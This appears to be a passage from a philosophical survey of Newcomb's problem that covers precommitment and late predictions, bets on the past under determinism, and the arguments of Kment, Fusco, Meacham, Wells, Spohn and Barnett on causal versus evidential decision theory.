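The paperclip version of the argument seems to have been persuasive because it relied on a different scenario. Its proponent conceded that he had been picturing a predictor that revised its forecast when the new agent took over. If the predictor does look again after seven and refills the box accordingly, the prediction is late, so the clause doesn't apply and both successors take one box.

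The doubters are right that the answer also depends on how much control the original program has over its successor's individual decisions, which one of them identified as the source of the disagreement. If the program can only choose between whole theories, such as keeping causal decision theory or always one-boxing, it cannot choose a successor with the clause. It has to weigh what it expects to gain from late predictions against what it expects to lose on early ones, and always one-boxing may well come out ahead. The program will also leave the clause out if writing it costs more than the $1,000 it would save on each early prediction, or if other agents will later read its code and reward those without such a clause. The standard description of the successor assumes that the clause is available and cheap, and that the successor will know when the predictor looked.

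### When the timing is uncertain

An agent may not know whether she is committing herself in time. Let c be the probability that the prediction comes after she binds herself, and suppose that she will take both boxes if she stays free. At R = 0.9, binding gains her 799,000 if the prediction is late and costs her 1,000 if it is early. An unconditional commitment to take one box therefore pays when

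c × 799,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

that is, when c is greater than 1/800. If she thinks the prediction is as likely to be late as early, binding is worth $399,000 to her. If she gives a late prediction one chance in a thousand, binding is worth −$200 and she should stay free.

For any accuracy above one half, the net value of binding is

c × (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

She gives up $1,000 in either case, and in return has a chance c of influencing the prediction. With a perfect predictor, binding is worthwhile if c is above 1/1000. The threshold rises to 1/200 at R = 0.6 and 1/20 at R = 0.51. So R affects how sure she must be that the prediction is early before she refuses to bind, even though it makes no difference to the value of binding after an early prediction.

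The answer changes if she will learn the timing before she chooses. She can then use a lock that closes only if the prediction was late, like the clause in the program. This lock gains her $799,000 after a late prediction and costs her nothing after an early one, so it is worth c × $799,000, which is positive for any c above zero. If c is one in a thousand, the conditional lock is worth $799, while the unconditional one is worth −$200. At even odds it is worth $399,500, only $500 more than the unconditional lock. The condition adds (1 − c) × $1,000 to the lock's value, so she should never pay more than $1,000 to add it.

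However, her information about the timing has to be very reliable. Suppose the lock depends on a report that is right 99% of the time, late and early predictions are equally likely, and the predictor is still right 90% of the time about whichever act she performs. After a late prediction, there is a 1% chance that the report is wrong and the lock is left open, which costs her $799,000 on average. Averaged over the two cases, this loses her $3,995. After an early prediction, there is a 99% chance that the report is right and the lock is left open, which saves her $1,000. Averaged the same way, this gains her $495. The unconditional lock is therefore better by $3,500. The report would have to be right more than 799 times in 800 to be worth using.

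If the program's successor will often be unsure when the predictor looked, the best clause for the program to write at seven o'clock tells the successor to take both boxes only when the chance that the predictor looked after seven is below 1/800. A successor with that clause would take only one box in nearly every case where it had any doubt about the timing.

### Betting on the past

All of these calculations hold the past fixed, and the usual theory of conditionals supports this. To work out what would have happened if she had acted differently, we imagine a world that is just like ours until shortly before the act and then departs from it.

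That becomes harder if determinism is true, because the state of the world at any time and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If the agent is going to take both boxes, a world in which she takes only one must have a different past or different laws. On David Lewis's account of conditionals, we keep almost all of the past and accept a "small miracle", a local violation of the actual laws just before the act.

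Some statements about the past are also hard to treat as independent of what we do. Arbital cites the computer scientist Gary Drescher, who says that in a deterministic world you control, in one sense, a proposition about the distant past. If you raise your hand today, it was true a billion years ago that the universe was in a state that would lead to your raising it today, and if you keep your hand down, that was not true.

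The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned propositions of this kind into bets. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a version in which the agent is certain that determinism is true. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, makes it inevitable that she will not raise her arm. She must now either raise it or not, with these payoffs:

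| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Do not raise it | win $1 | lose $10 |

She cannot influence yesterday's state or the laws, so a causal decision theorist uses the same credence in P for both acts. If that credence is p, raising her arm is worth 11p − 1 and not raising it is worth 11p − 10. Raising it is better by $9 whatever p is, just as two-boxing is better by $1,000.

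But she is certain that P is true exactly when she does not raise her arm, so she loses $1 if she raises it and wins $1 if she doesn't. If determinism is true, she cannot win $10 by raising her arm or lose $10 by keeping it down, the two outcomes that make raising it look attractive. Ahmed concludes that she should keep her arm down. Kment agrees, and compares raising it to betting that you are not making that very bet.

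The example is a stronger challenge to causal decision theory than Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor. A two-boxer can hope that the predictor made a mistake and that she will leave with $1,001,000, whereas someone who raises her arm is certain that she will lose a dollar.

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, replied to a related bet by denying that the agent has any real choice if determinism is true. He concluded that she should consider only the case where it is false, in which raising her arm is better. Kment answers with another bet, offered to an agent who is very confident of determinism but not certain. If determinism is true, betting on it wins $1,000,000 and betting against it loses $1,000,000. If it is false, betting on it pays nothing and betting against it pays $1. By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the case she thinks most likely and bet against determinism, risking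 $1,000,000 to win $1.

### Kment's revision

Kment keeps the idea that the agent should hold fixed whatever her decision does not affect, but he thinks orthodox causal decision theorists don't apply it thoroughly enough. The laws of nature are among the things she cannot affect, and in Ahmed's bet, the laws and the past together guarantee that P is true only if she keeps her arm down. A causal decision theorist who imagines raising her arm and winning $10 is not holding that guarantee fixed. Kment describes considering such possibilities as a form of wishful thinking.

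His own rule says that the agent should ask how well an option would turn out given the facts that her decision does not affect, assuming that those facts leave the option open. Under determinism, if yesterday's state and the laws leave raising her arm open, they guarantee that she raises it. P is then false, and raising her arm is worth −1. By the same reasoning, not raising it is worth 1.

Under Kment's rule, what the agent should do in Newcomb's problem depends on whether she believes that facts beyond her influence settle what she will do. If she is certain that they do, the rule agrees with evidential decision theory and she should take one box. If she is certain that they don't, it agrees with causal decision theory and she should take both. If she is unsure, the value of each act is a weighted average of its values under the two theories.

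Even a small credence in determinism can be enough to make one-boxing the better choice. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not determinism holds, and the agent thinks she is as likely to take one box as both. If determinism is true, one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000. If it is false, they are worth 500,000 and 501,000. On Kment's formula, one-boxing then has the higher value if her credence in determinism exceeds about 0.2%. Hardly anyone who has thought about the question is that sure that determinism is false, so most people who accepted his theory would take one box in this example, whether the prediction was made early or late, and would not need a lock.

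Kment considers the objection that his theory gives too much weight to a small difference. Suppose an agent is certain that facts beyond her influence give one of the two acts a 99% chance but don't determine which she will perform. One-boxing is then worth 500,000 to her and two-boxing 501,000, and these values stay the same if she is instead certain that the chance is 99.9%, 99.99% and so on. But if she becomes certain that those facts fully determine her act, the values jump to 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing.

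Kment replies that her relevant beliefs jump too. As long as both acts are open, she learns nothing about the box from learning that one-boxing is open, but once she is certain that only one act is open and learns that it is one-boxing, she can conclude that the box is almost certainly full. This explains the jump, but it relies on the premise that she should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is open to her, and anyone who finds the jump incredible has a reason to doubt that premise. It is also strange that the right choice of boxes should depend on whether physics is deterministic when the predictor is equally accurate either way.

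### Fusco's defence

The philosopher Adam Elga developed Ahmed's challenge into a proof that seems to show that a causal decision theorist cannot justify the choices she would want to make in two bets. In the first, she wins a prize if she raises her hand and a certain deterministic theory of physics is true, or if she keeps it down and the theory is false. She is very confident that the theory is true, so she should raise her hand. The second bet is a Newcomb problem. She receives a large sum if the past was such that, according to the same theory, she would raise her hand, and a smaller additional sum if she keeps it down. A two-boxer keeps it down. Elga proved that no single set of credences can make both choices best, assuming that she never imagines an act together with a past and laws that rule it out.

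Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's proof but denies that it shows that causal decision theory is mistaken. She treats the laws of nature as a very accurate predictor. As the agent leans towards one act while deliberating, she becomes more confident that the laws predicted it. She can therefore start with the same credences in both bets but have different ones by the time she acts, because the prizes have led her to lean towards different acts. Elga's proof only rules out her making both choices with the same credences.

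Fusco illustrates this with a woman from Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. She starts 75% confident that she will stay and that the predictor expected her to. Staying then has an expected value of $7.50 and going has one of $3.75. As she settles on staying, she becomes more confident that the $10 is in Hoboken.

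On another day, a second predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus either way. Starting from the same 75%, staying is worth $15 and going is worth $20, so she gets on the bus. On the way she becomes increasingly sure that the $20 is not in her account, but going is still worth $5 more than staying. She has made opposite choices from the same starting point without being inconsistent.

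One could object that she faces both problems at once, but Fusco replies that the payoffs must then be added together, which makes a new problem. With the two New Jersey offers combined, staying pays $30 or nothing and going pays $25 or $20, depending on the prediction. Neither act dominates the other, so a causal decision theorist has no standing commitment to either.

Fusco favours choosing, if possible, an act that still looks at least as good as any alternative once the agent is nearly certain she will perform it. Decision theorists call such an act ratifiable. In the first New Jersey case, both staying and going are ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is, because it is better than one-boxing by $1,000 however sure she becomes of either act.

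Fusco's defence answers the charge that a two-boxer cannot bet sensibly on the laws of nature, but it helps less with Ahmed's bet on the past. In that case, raising her arm is better for the agent by $9 at every credence, so no change of credence during deliberation can make keeping it down the better option. An agent who follows Fusco's rule will raise her arm, become certain that she has lost a dollar, and believe that she would have lost ten by keeping it down. Anyone who shares Ahmed's judgement about the case will find this belief about losing ten absurd, since the agent was certain throughout that keeping her arm down would go with winning.

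Fusco also doesn't say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. She argues that the agent can decide what to do without settling that question, as long as the agent takes the prediction to be causally independent of her act. An agent who accepts this will treat an early prediction as before. While she deliberates about the lock, she may change her mind about what the predictor put in the box, but she will still value binding herself at −$1,000.

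## Is it a fault in the theory to lose for want of a chance to commit?

A causal decision theorist who did not commit to one-boxing before the prediction usually leaves with $1,000, while one-boxers usually leave with $1 million. One-boxers have long treated this gap as evidence against her theory. She can blame her circumstances, since she would have had the million too if she had been given enough notice and a way to commit. Whether that excuses the theory depends on how wealth bears on rationality, and on whether it is fair to judge a theory by the results of agents who cannot commit.

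### The argument from wealth

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis recorded how one-boxers taunted two-boxers like him by asking, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer. If the predictor is 90% accurate, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000.

It is harder to say how the conclusion follows. On one version of the argument, a rational choice is one with the highest expected return, meaning the average return of those who make it. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, points out that this average is the evidential value of the choice, so the argument assumes evidential decision theory from the start. He thinks it works better as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is that they choose more rationally.

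Two-boxers usually reply, following Gibbard and Harper, that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis and James Joyce also accept this reply. Lewis adds that two-boxers never had a choice about getting the million, because there was no million to take when they chose. He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since one-boxing does not cause the reward.

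The reply shows that a two-boxer can accept the figures without contradicting herself. Meacham finds it unsatisfying because it gives nobody a new reason to think two-boxing is rational. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that the reply is false if taken literally, because the predictor pays people it expects to take one box, whether or not one-boxing is irrational. Greene thinks two-boxers should simply accept that rational agents end up worse off in this problem.

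Lewis had hoped to show that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich on anyone's account of rationality. He tested this by imagining a predictor that leaves a million only for people it expects to make the choice that *evidential* decision theory calls irrational. Suppose that choice is one-boxing. An agent who trusts the predictor expects a million if she takes one box and no million if she takes both, so one-boxing is rational by the evidential standard, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that two-boxing is the irrational choice leads to the same contradiction. If the two choices are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so the choices are not tied.

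No such predictor is possible, and Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem is sure, as she chooses, that a large prize awaits only the act her theory rejects, but an evidential decision theorist can never be sure of this about her own theory. Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality*, also argues that comparing wealth does not settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

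### Who had the chance to get rich?

Wells defends the causal reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the usual ones, but an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Every month a blue-eyed agent takes one box and a green-eyed agent takes both, and only the first grows rich. Yet the blue-eyed agent gives up $1,000 a month, and the green-eyed agent could not have done any better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers tend to have some neural property that two-boxers lack, and people with that property get more chances to win a million.

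Bluecomb shows that a gap in wealth can come from unequal opportunities, but it does not quite show that the gap in Newcomb's problem does. An agent in Bluecomb knows her eye colour, so her choice gives her no new evidence about the money, and evidential decision theory, like causal decision theory, recommends taking both boxes. In Newcomb's problem she does not know what the scan revealed, and the property it detects may be part of how she decides, so a one-boxer can deny that this property is a mere circumstance like eye colour.

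Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, traces the disagreement to what counts as facing the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which supporters of causal decision theory choose from a five-star menu, while supporters of evidential decision theory choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but that doesn't support its theory. Schwarz would compare only agents for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the opaque box. Two-boxers then always get $1,000 more. Arif Ahmed would compare agents who have the same information, and then one-boxers do better. Schwarz admits that neither of them can justify his choice of comparison without assuming what he wants to prove.

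In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a fairer comparison through a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. If both players receive the same series of boxes, whether the one-boxer's or the two-boxer's, taking both boxes averages $1,000 more than taking one. But giving both players the same boxes removes the accuracy that defines the problem. If the predictor is 90% accurate, a one-boxer who received the two-boxer's boxes would face predictions that were wrong nine times in ten.

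The two-boxer in the dialogue eventually stops trying to equalise opportunities. She proposes to measure the wealth a choice creates, which is how much more it pays than the alternative would have with the same boxes. By this measure, two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000.

Another game shows a drawback of this standard. One envelope holds $20. A second holds $100 if a predictor that is right 90% of the time expected the player to take the $20, and is empty otherwise. Someone who takes the $20 passes up an envelope worth $90 on average, and so forgoes $70. Someone who takes the second envelope gets $10 on average and forgoes only $10. The two-boxer concludes that one must take the second envelope, even though those who do so end up poorer on average. She is consistent, but anyone who thought wealth mattered will see this as a reason to reject her measure.

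### Cases where evidential decision theorists lose

Two-boxers have also argued that the comparison of wealth would condemn evidential decision theory as well. Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. Both theories tell her to take both, since she can already see the money. A good predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find $1,000 in one box and nothing in the other. Someone who would take only the first box *whatever she saw in it* usually finds a million there. (The rules exclude anyone disposed to do the opposite of whatever the boxes show the predictor expected, since no predictor could be right about her.)

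If wealth is a sign of rationality, it is apparently rational to walk away with an empty box and leave $1,000 in plain view. Supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory recommend taking one box here. Most evidential decision theorists don't, so they need a reason why the argument from wealth works against two-boxers but not against them.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, constructed a case in which followers of causal decision theory actually come out ahead. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. The agent must bet on one team in every game:

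| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | win $1 | lose $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | lose $1 | win $2 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells a causal decision theorist whether she will win or lose it. She ignores the announcement because it has no effect on the game. She bets on the Yankees every time, which is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 a game, and expects to finish $7 up.

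An evidential decision theorist takes what she hears into account and bets on the Red Sox either way. If she hears that she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She expects to win once and lose nine times, for a net loss of $7.

Ahmed and Huw Price object in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012) that the example is subtly incoherent. Ahmed also argues, independently of that objection, that the only returns that count are those the agent can foresee on her evidence when she bets. Once she knows that she will win, betting on the Red Sox does have the better return. Schwarz answers that this amounts to judging the theories by evidential value, and that the argument for evidential decision theory therefore assumes that theory.

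### Satan's Apple and the Binding Principle

The losers in the last two cases would have done better if they could have committed themselves earlier. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that such losses do not count against a theory. Their best-known example does not involve a predictor.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he soon gets through them all. She likes apple, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and expulsion is worth −10.

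When Satan offers the first piece, Eve reasons that one piece more or less cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one. Taking this piece therefore leaves her half an apple better off, whatever she does about the others. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused them all. If she could bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden.

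The argument assumes that Eve's choice about one piece does not influence her later choices. If she believed that refusing the first piece would make her refuse the rest, she should refuse it. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that, without such influence, each of her choices is rational. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about a single piece on her behalf. Each adviser is right to recommend taking his piece, but together their recommendations get her expelled. In their view, Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational.

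Meacham generalises this into what he calls the Binding Principle. If a theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory.

Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, and the Binding Principle excuses their theory for what happens to Eve and for the losses of an agent without a lock who faces a late prediction. But Meacham shows that the principle helps evidential decision theory more. An evidential decision theorist who can bind herself will commit to taking one box before she looks into the transparent boxes, and will usually find the million. She will also commit to the Yankees before the predictor speaks, and expect to finish $7 up. Under the principle, her losses without these commitments do not count against her theory.

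The principle cannot excuse causal decision theory if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, because she then loses whether or not she can bind herself. Accepting the principle therefore removes the two-boxers' counterexamples but leaves one-boxers with a case that two-boxers cannot match.

### Why Meacham rejects the principle

Meacham's main objection to the principle is that an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, and a theory's good advice in that problem does not excuse any bad advice in the original one. Showing that Eve would have done well if she could bind herself therefore does not defend the theory's advice to her when she can't.

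He supports this with a parallel case from Gibbard and Harper. A man knows that Death, a very good predictor, has written down whether it expects to find him in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. If he follows causal decision theory, the more he inclines to one city, the safer he will think the other. Some defenders of the theory reply that this problem disappears if he can choose a mixed act, which means letting a random device decide. A fair coin that Death cannot foresee would give him a 50% chance of surviving.

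Few philosophers accept that reply, and Meacham thinks they are right not to. The coin gives the man new options, and Death can no longer predict where he will go. Such a coin would be valuable, but so would omniscience, and nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice to ordinary people on the grounds that it gives good advice to omniscient ones.

The parallel between coins and locks is sound on the main point, since both add options. But the coin helps only if we weaken the predictor, whereas a lock works because the predictor can still foresee what the agent will do. Someone might therefore say that the lock only removes a limitation in the agent, while the coin changes the problem she faces. That difference doesn't save the principle, because most people who want advice have the limitation, and a theory of rational choice has to advise them as they are.

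Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that no particular theory is to blame for a bad result if no theory can avoid it without binding. This does not help Eve's theory, because some rules would keep her in the Garden without a lock. They require an agent to do what she planned, as McClennen's does, or what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. Such rules have odd results too, and Meacham grants that causal or evidential decision theory could still be the best theory overall. He insists only that the losses count against a theory.

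Without the Binding Principle, the transparent boxes and the baseball bets count against evidential decision theory again, and the argument from wealth no longer favours it over causal decision theory. Causal decision theory also has an embarrassing result in a different case. Suppose the man in the story starts halfway between the two cities, an hour from each, and chooses one step at a time. Jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, five hours away. He turns back whenever he becomes convinced that Death is waiting ahead, so he spends four hours wandering. The principle would have excused this result, because he would pick a city and go there if he could bind himself.

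### A game with a fair coin

Wells looked for a case that separates the two theories while giving everyone the same opportunities. Making the boxes transparent doesn't achieve this, because the predictor still favours some agents over others. Charging agents a small fee to avoid looking into the opaque box doesn't achieve it either. An evidential decision theorist pays the fee but still ends up richer than a causal decision theorist, who looks and takes both boxes.

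In Wells's own game, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it:

| | Cheque in the box | Bill in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Take it for free | gain $6,000 | lose $4,000 |
| Pay $3,000 for it | gain $3,000 | lose $7,000 |

Nobody would pay if that were all, but after the coin toss a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay and sets a light. The predictor turns the light on if it expects her to take the box for free and the box holds the cheque, and off if it expects her to pay and the box holds the bill. In the other two cases, it tosses another coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before she decides, or spend $2,000 to decide without looking.

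Suppose the predictor is perfect and an evidential decision theorist sees that the light is on. If she pays, the predictor expected that, and the light could then be on only if the box holds the cheque, so she is sure to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is two-thirds and that option is worth about $2,667, so she pays.

If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it certainly holds the bill and she loses $4,000. If she pays, there is a one-third chance that it holds the cheque and her expected loss is about $3,667, so she pays again. She can foresee all this, so she expects looking at the light to cost her $2,000 on average. If she spends $2,000 not to look, she will take the box for free and have a net loss of only $1,000 on average, so she spends it. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000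 on average. The two theories also disagree in this way if the predictor is 99% reliable.

A fair coin settled what was in the box before the predictor did anything, so the evidential decision theorist cannot say that someone stacked the game against her. Wells concludes that evidential decision theory is false. The evidential decision theorist can still say that she lost only because she could not bind herself. If she could write both decisions on a card and have someone else carry them out, she would do as well as her rival. Wells answers that her rival cannot bind herself either, and that something both of them lack cannot explain why one does worse. This is a good answer, but it works equally well against a causal decision theorist who has lost to a late prediction and blames being unable to bind herself. The one-boxers could not bind themselves either, so the causal decision theorist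 has to go back to saying that they had better opportunities.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that paying to avoid information is less damaging when the agent does it to control a later choice. In their example, no later choice depends on the payment. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. They then show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory in between. The light is red with probability 0.9 if he faces torture and 0.1 if he doesn't. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too.

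Suppose John sees a red light. If he does not pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, the light is weaker evidence of torture, because he may have rigged it himself earlier, and his confidence should be between 50% and 90%. Under evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay if he cares enough about torture, although the captors torture people who pay just as often as people who don't. This calculation depends on a disputed view of how evidence works for someone who doesn't know which round he is in. A defender of evidential decision theory can also use the excuse that John had no chance to bind himself. Before he sees any light, his chance of torture is one half whether or not he is going to pay, so an evidential decision theorist would gladly commit at that point to keeping his dollar.

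### Testing acts or testing theories

Greene defends a family of "success-first" theories, including Gauthier's and McClennen's, which tie rationality more closely to doing well. He compares testing a decision theory to testing a drug. In both, we vary one thing, hold fixed whatever it does not affect, and see what changes. In Newcomb's problem, we can vary either the act or the decision theory that the agent uses.

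If we vary only the act, the contents of the boxes stay fixed, and taking both earns $1,000 more, whether the second box is opaque or transparent. If we vary the theory the agent follows, starting before the prediction, the prediction changes too, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get $1 million in both versions. Both comparisons concern causal effects, so on Greene's view a one-boxer need not give up causal reasoning. His test of varying the theory also differs from evidential decision theory in the smoking case, because following a theory that forbids smoking doesn't prevent the lesion and only deprives the agent of the pleasure of smoking.

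Greene requires the test to be fair. The agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited power to calculate, and they must not be rewarded or punished merely for holding a particular theory. If a demon kills everyone who follows causal decision theory, that doesn't count against the theory, just as poisoning the patients who take a drug doesn't count against the drug. Newcomb's predictor meets the last condition because it responds to what an agent will do, whatever theory leads her to do it.

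He tests theories because he thinks it would be odd for rationality itself to hold people back once we set aside differences in ability, belief and luck. A causal decision theorist can accept the results of both experiments and still say that only the first is relevant to her choice at the boxes, because there she is choosing an act. The second shows which theory she would have had reason to adopt earlier, and she already agreed about that when she offered to pay for the lock.

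Greene excludes predictions made before the agent was born. Her decision theory could not have influenced them, so an experiment on them would test whatever produced her, not how she decides. His verdicts on causal decision theory are therefore the opposite of those that follow from the Binding Principle. He counts it against the theory that an agent without a lock loses when the prediction is late, though that loss is excusable under the principle, and he sets aside the loss from a prediction made before birth, the only one that is not.

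### Does the theory recommend itself?

In 1982 Brian Skyrms asked whether a decision rule would select itself if it were used to choose between decision rules. Meacham makes the question precise using the comprehensive strategies from his account of binding. On his definition, a rule recommends itself, given an agent's beliefs and desires, if the strategies its followers actually carry out are among those the rule ranks highest.

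A decision rule is not always at fault when it ranks another strategy above following the rule itself. If an agent knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it, her rule may rank always betting on heads above following the rule with a faulty memory. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to learn from evidence in the standard way, keep the same values and stick to their rule.

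Even for these agents, both theories sometimes fail. Before she sees the transparent boxes, an evidential decision theorist prefers taking one box whatever she sees to what she will actually do. Before Satan's first offer, a causal decision theorist would rather follow a rule that stops after a hundred pieces. Both failures disappear if the agents can bind themselves, because they will then choose the commitment their theory ranks highest and get the outcome of the better strategy.

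Wells thinks the failure is worse for evidential decision theory, because his cases involve only two decisions each, whereas Eve gets into trouble only when she faces an infinite series of them. But Newcomb's problem with a late prediction is finite too. Before the predictor examines her, a causal decision theorist ranks a one-boxing strategy above her own, although she expects to stay rational, forget nothing and keep the same values. If she has no way to commit to one-boxing, her theory recommends two-boxing.

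If the prediction came before the agent's birth, causal decision theory always ranks two-boxing highest, whether or not she can bind herself in advance. It therefore recommends that she follow it.

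## Can an agent act on a commitment it never made?

An agent who reaches the boxes without having precommitted can still ask what she would have committed to if she had had the chance, and then do it. Several theories make this a rule, which she can follow even if she had never heard of the predictor before today. But the commitment has to be imagined as made at some particular time, and when the prediction came first, the recommendation depends on how far back that time is.

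### Meacham's cohesive expected utility

Meacham constructed one such rule to show that an agent who cannot bind herself need not come to grief in cases like Satan's Apple. The rule ranks comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

CS is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with the strategy. Each wᵢ is a possible world, a complete way things could turn out, and the sum runs over all of them. iu gives the agent's initial utilities, and ic her initial credences. The colon is a placeholder whose meaning depends on the version of the theory. In the evidential version, ic(wᵢ : CS) is the probability of wᵢ conditional on her following the strategy. In the causal version, it is the probability that wᵢ would come about if she followed it. The agent finds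 the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to the problem she faces.

What she has learned still matters, because her current credences are part of the decision problem to which the strategy assigns an act. They play no part in ranking the strategies, however. Nor do her current utilities, so someone whose values have changed must serve the old ones. Meacham therefore offers a second formula:

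CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

Here u gives her current utilities, and cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that her initial credences were icᵢ. She averages over the initial credences she might have had, weighting each by cr(icᵢ).

Both formulas rank a strategy on the assumption that the agent will stick to it, so they can recommend a bad choice. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but will probably drink if she goes. Going and not drinking ranks highest, so both formulas recommend that she go to the bar.

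### A prediction from before she was born

Suppose the predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty before the agent was born. No strategy she follows can affect the contents, so the causal version agrees with ordinary causal decision theory that two-boxing is better by $1,000, whatever her initial credence p that the box is full. If the predictor instead examined her at age twenty, one-boxing gains her as much as binding herself before the examination would, and she takes one box without a lock. This result requires us to suppose that she has followed the strategy since birth, so that the predictor can detect it. If we supposed that only her choice at the boxes were different, the prediction would stay the same and she would take both. Her birth is therefore the cutoff, as seven o'clock was for the program that could rewrite itself.

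Meacham considers three meanings for "initial credences". They could be the first credences the agent ever had, though he finds it arbitrary to favour her first over her last. They could be the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, which philosophers call ur-priors. Or they could be the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation.

For the causal version, the choice does not affect a prediction made before birth. It can change p but not the advantage of two-boxing. Taking away an agent's evidence does not move her to an earlier time, and only an earlier commitment could have affected the prediction. Barnett's Oxford philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, credits Greene with the similar point that one-boxers reason from a different time, not from different evidence.

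The evidential version is more sensitive to the choice of priors. Suppose an agent is born knowing that the opaque box is empty. If the rule uses her first credences, she takes both boxes. If it instead uses ur-priors that lack this knowledge but reflect the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing has the higher value, so she takes only the opaque box, even though she has always known it is empty.

Even in its causal version, Meacham's rule departs from causal decision theory. An agent who follows it, and whom the predictor examined at twenty, takes one box even though she knows that taking both would make her $1,000 richer. She no longer chooses by what she now believes her act would cause. Meacham replies that it begs the question to call this unreasonable if "reasonable" just means what standard decision theory recommends. He thinks we should judge the rule by whether its verdicts are intuitively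 correct, and he grants that some of them are not.

### Spohn: the decision as a common cause

Spohn wants to keep causal decision theory but change the causal diagram. He adds the agent's decision, with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction.

He argues that if we delete the decision from this diagram, we must draw an arrow between the act and the prediction to record how the decision connected them. He calls this a "shadow arrow" because it represents the missing common cause, not an influence of the act on the past. An agent who calculates with the shorter diagram finds that one-boxing is better.

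The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn a similar diagram in 1982 and reached the opposite conclusion. In his diagram, an unidentified factor causes both the prediction and the agent's decision. Since that factor can influence her act only through her beliefs, desires and intentions, an agent who knows these learns nothing more about the factor from her act. Her act then gives her no evidence about the money, so she should take both boxes. Spohn accepts this reasoning for Eells's diagram, but thinks the common cause may be the decision itself. His case depends on decisions having effects other than the acts they lead to. He points to everyday life, where we read people's intentions from their faces and gestures before they act.

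Spohn has a fair claim to be a causal decision theorist. Every arrow in his full diagram is an ordinary causal one, and he would not advise someone with a gene for both smoking and cancer to abstain. But he makes an exception to a principle he describes as characteristic of the theory, that an act is probabilistically independent of whatever it does not causally influence. The exception applies when the agent's own intention is the common cause. He must also place her decision before the prediction. He suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along, but she was not committed before she existed. If the prediction was made before her birth, there is no arrow from her decision to it, and she should take both boxes.

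*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing. It adds non-causal knowledge to causal models, and so moves further from a purely causal theory than Spohn does.

### Choosing a policy by its effects

Barnett's "policy-based causal decision theory" places the common cause in the agent's policy. Ordinary causal decision theory and Barnett's version can use the same diagram, with arrows from the policy to both the act and the prediction. They differ in which variable the agent imagines setting:

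Ordinary version: EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(ACT = a)) × U(o)

Policy-based version: EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = πₐ)) × U(o)

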